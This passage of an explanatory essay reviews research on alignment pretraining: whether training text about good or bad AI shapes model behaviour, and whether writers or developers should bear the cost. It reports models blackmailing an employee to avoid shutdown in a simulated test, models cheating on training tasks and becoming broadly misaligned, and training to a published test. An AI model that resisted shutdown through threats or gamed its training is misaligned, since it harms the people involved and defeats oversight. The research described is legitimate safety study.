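| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
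| Bad behavior added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Good behavior added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Bad behavior added at the end | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Good behavior added at the end | 1% | 1% | 9% |

Text about well-behaved AI cut the score from 45 to 9 percent. The score fell almost as far on the textbook questions, so the model hadn't simply memorized answers. But those questions have the same format as the others and cover similar risks.

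Removing text about AI helped much less than adding good examples. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on little text about AI doesn't learn what is at stake in these situations. The added documents often describe an AI that considers the bad action and rejects it.

The evidence that text about bad AI does harm is more mixed. A score of 51 percent is about what guessing would produce, and adding this text throughout training had no effect on the textbook questions. Adding it at the end raised the scores much more clearly, to 74 and 68 percent.

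The researchers also tried adding classic novels rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion. These worked much less well than the documents, perhaps because most of each novel is about something other than AI.

### What survived later training

All the models then went through the same later training, on about 2 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse responses. The gap between the model with good examples throughout and the ordinary model shrank from 36 points to 25, about two thirds of its original size.

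The model that learned from bad behavior throughout ended with a lower score than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues think later training may more easily correct behavior that the model already represents well. But when they added the bad examples at the end, the model was still worse than the ordinary one after later training.

In December 2025, an earlier version of *Alignment Pretraining* reported that further training on harmless tasks, such as programming, made some models revert to what they had learned from the original text. When the researchers repeated this with far more training, the pattern disappeared, and they concluded that they had mostly been interpreting noise.

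The good examples also did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad answers starts behaving badly in general. For instance, all four main models did this after training on bad medical advice.

General ability fell slightly. On seven standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and other skills, the ordinary model averaged 49 percent, the model with good examples throughout averaged 45 percent, and the one that got them at the end averaged 47 percent. Some of the drop may be chance, because the researchers trained each model only once.

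### Tests on larger models

A model that picks the right answer on a multiple-choice test may still behave badly on real tasks. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes an attempt to check this with a model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025. The researchers trained the model on some of Tice and colleagues' documents and then taught it to reason about mathematics and code.

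On the multiple-choice questions, good examples still helped and bad ones still hurt, but the differences were smaller. In more realistic chats, models trained on good examples and models trained on bad ones mostly behaved about equally well, and both did at least as well as a model trained on neither. When the models acted as agents, the averages didn't differ significantly. In some tests, the bad examples led to better behavior than the good ones. The researchers had no firm explanation, but suggested that either kind of example might make a model more alert to misbehavior. They left out safety training, so a finished product might respond differently.

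Anthropic had more success in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The company trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and on stories about admirable AIs. In a simulated test where a model can try to avoid being shut down by threatening to expose an employee's affair, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a separate experiment on a smaller model, the benefit of such documents lasted through reinforcement learning. Anthropic's documents explain principles and character as well as showing good choices, which may be why they worked better than OpenAI's, but the two companies also used different models and tests.

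In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found that the effect of such documents can be fragile. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships, and trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of text about AIs that follow a charter of fair rules. They then gave it 8,192 examples in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest crew. When the charter later called for a more expensive crew, the model followed it 90 percent of the time. When 164 of the examples instead favored the cheapest crew over the charter, that rate fell to 13 percent, though the model still endorsed the charter when asked about it.

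Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, report a similar gap between words and behavior. They added documents that described cheating on training tasks as acceptable, hoping that a model that later learned to cheat wouldn't become misaligned in other ways. The models spoke favorably of cheating but still became broadly misaligned.

So text about AI can change how a model behaves, but a small amount of later training can outweigh it. None of these studies measured how much the stories and warnings already on the web affect today's largest models. Their influence may be shrinking because, according to Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, developers greatly increased later training during 2025.

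### A side effect of ordinary writing

If a story does make models behave worse, the harm is an externality. The author sells the story to a magazine, a developer trains on it, and years later somebody gets worse treatment from a chatbot. The author didn't intend this and pays nothing for it. Similarly, the author of a story about a loyal robot earns nothing extra if it makes models behave better.

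Each text's share of the effect is tiny. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, roughly 7.4 million documents about bad behavior raised the score by 6 points, or less than a millionth of a point each. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario about AI escaping human control, makes a similar argument in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*. It calls anything it writes "a drop in the ocean" and expects the benefit of getting people to think about AI's future to be much larger. The group has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the experiment supports its claim that its own writing has little effect.

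An essay that leads a developer to fix a dangerous fault in a model benefits everyone the model affects. Such warnings are public goods, like answers on Stack Overflow, so people probably write too few of them, and a charge would lead them to write even fewer. Tice and colleagues relied on such writing, including *AI 2027*, for their test questions.

A charge would also require someone to decide which texts are harmful. The word list in the experiment removed a news report about a public discussion of military AI ethics at Carnegie Mellon University. That was acceptable in an experiment, but a tax authority using a similar list would charge people for reporting the news. And since text about bad AI sometimes seems to improve models' behavior, the authority wouldn't know whether to tax a given story or subsidize it.

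### Who could correct the effect most cheaply

In 1970 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should generally place the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. Writers are poor candidates because they can't test what their work does to a model, and many of them are dead. If 10 million texts contributed equally to $10 million of harm a year, each author would owe $1 a year, and collecting it would cost more than that.

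There are fewer publishers, and they could label stories about AI so that developers can filter them out. But they don't know the effect of a story either, and copies may circulate without the label. A publisher that had to pay for the harm might stop accepting such stories.

The developer can see all the training text, compare models trained with and without some of it, and correct the result for every user at once, without anyone else changing what they write or read. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, adding good examples at the end used 1 billion tokens, less than 0.2 percent of the training text, so the extra computing would have cost roughly $60. Half of those tokens were new documents, which would cost another $500 to write at $1 per million tokens. A leading developer would pay far more to train and test a large model, but it could spread the cost over hundreds of millions of users.

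Adding text also looks better than filtering. When the researchers added good examples throughout, the score after later training was 9 percent. Filtering out other text about AI as well lowered it only to 7 percent.

Anthropic's experience supports placing the responsibility on developers. Its public summary, *Teaching Claude why*, reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96 percent of tests, while every model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has avoided it completely. The company achieved this by changing its training, without asking anyone to stop writing about evil AI. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), Anthropic mainly attributed the blackmail to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". But Kutasov and colleagues didn't remove such text and retrain the model, so the role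 of fiction is an inference. They also found a gap in Anthropic's later training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats and didn't teach Claude how to behave when using tools on its own.

### When a developer would do too little

A developer has good reason to fix behavior that drives customers away, but less reason to prevent harm to other people. Suppose a correction would cost $2 million, save the developer $1 million in lost business and spare other people $5 million in harm. The developer won't make the correction unless it has to pay for at least some of that harm. A liability rule could make it pay without anyone tracing the model's behavior to particular stories.

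Competition could also discourage corrections that reduce ability. Safer behavior may be worth a drop of 2 to 4 points on standard tests, but a developer that accepts the drop could lose customers to one that doesn't.

If regulators or customers judge developers by a published test, developers may train for that test. Kutasov and colleagues reduced Claude's misbehavior on their simulated tests from 22 percent to about 3 percent by training it on similar situations, with responses that explained its ethical reasoning, but this did little for its behavior in general. They got the same improvement on the tests from a much smaller set of conversations in which Claude advised users on their own ethical dilemmas, and this also did more for its behavior on a broader assessment. A developer rewarded for one result has little reason to improve anything else, which is also a problem with the scores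 that decide what a creators' fund pays for. Independent testers could help by keeping some of their tests secret.

Small developers may not be able to afford good documents and tests, and large ones have little reason to share theirs. Tice and colleagues published their documents for anyone to use, and public grants could pay for more. But a company that adapts another developer's model can undo that developer's work, perhaps without noticing, as the 164 examples in the shipping experiment suggest. In that case, it would make sense for the company that did the last round of training to bear the cost, since it can test the finished model.
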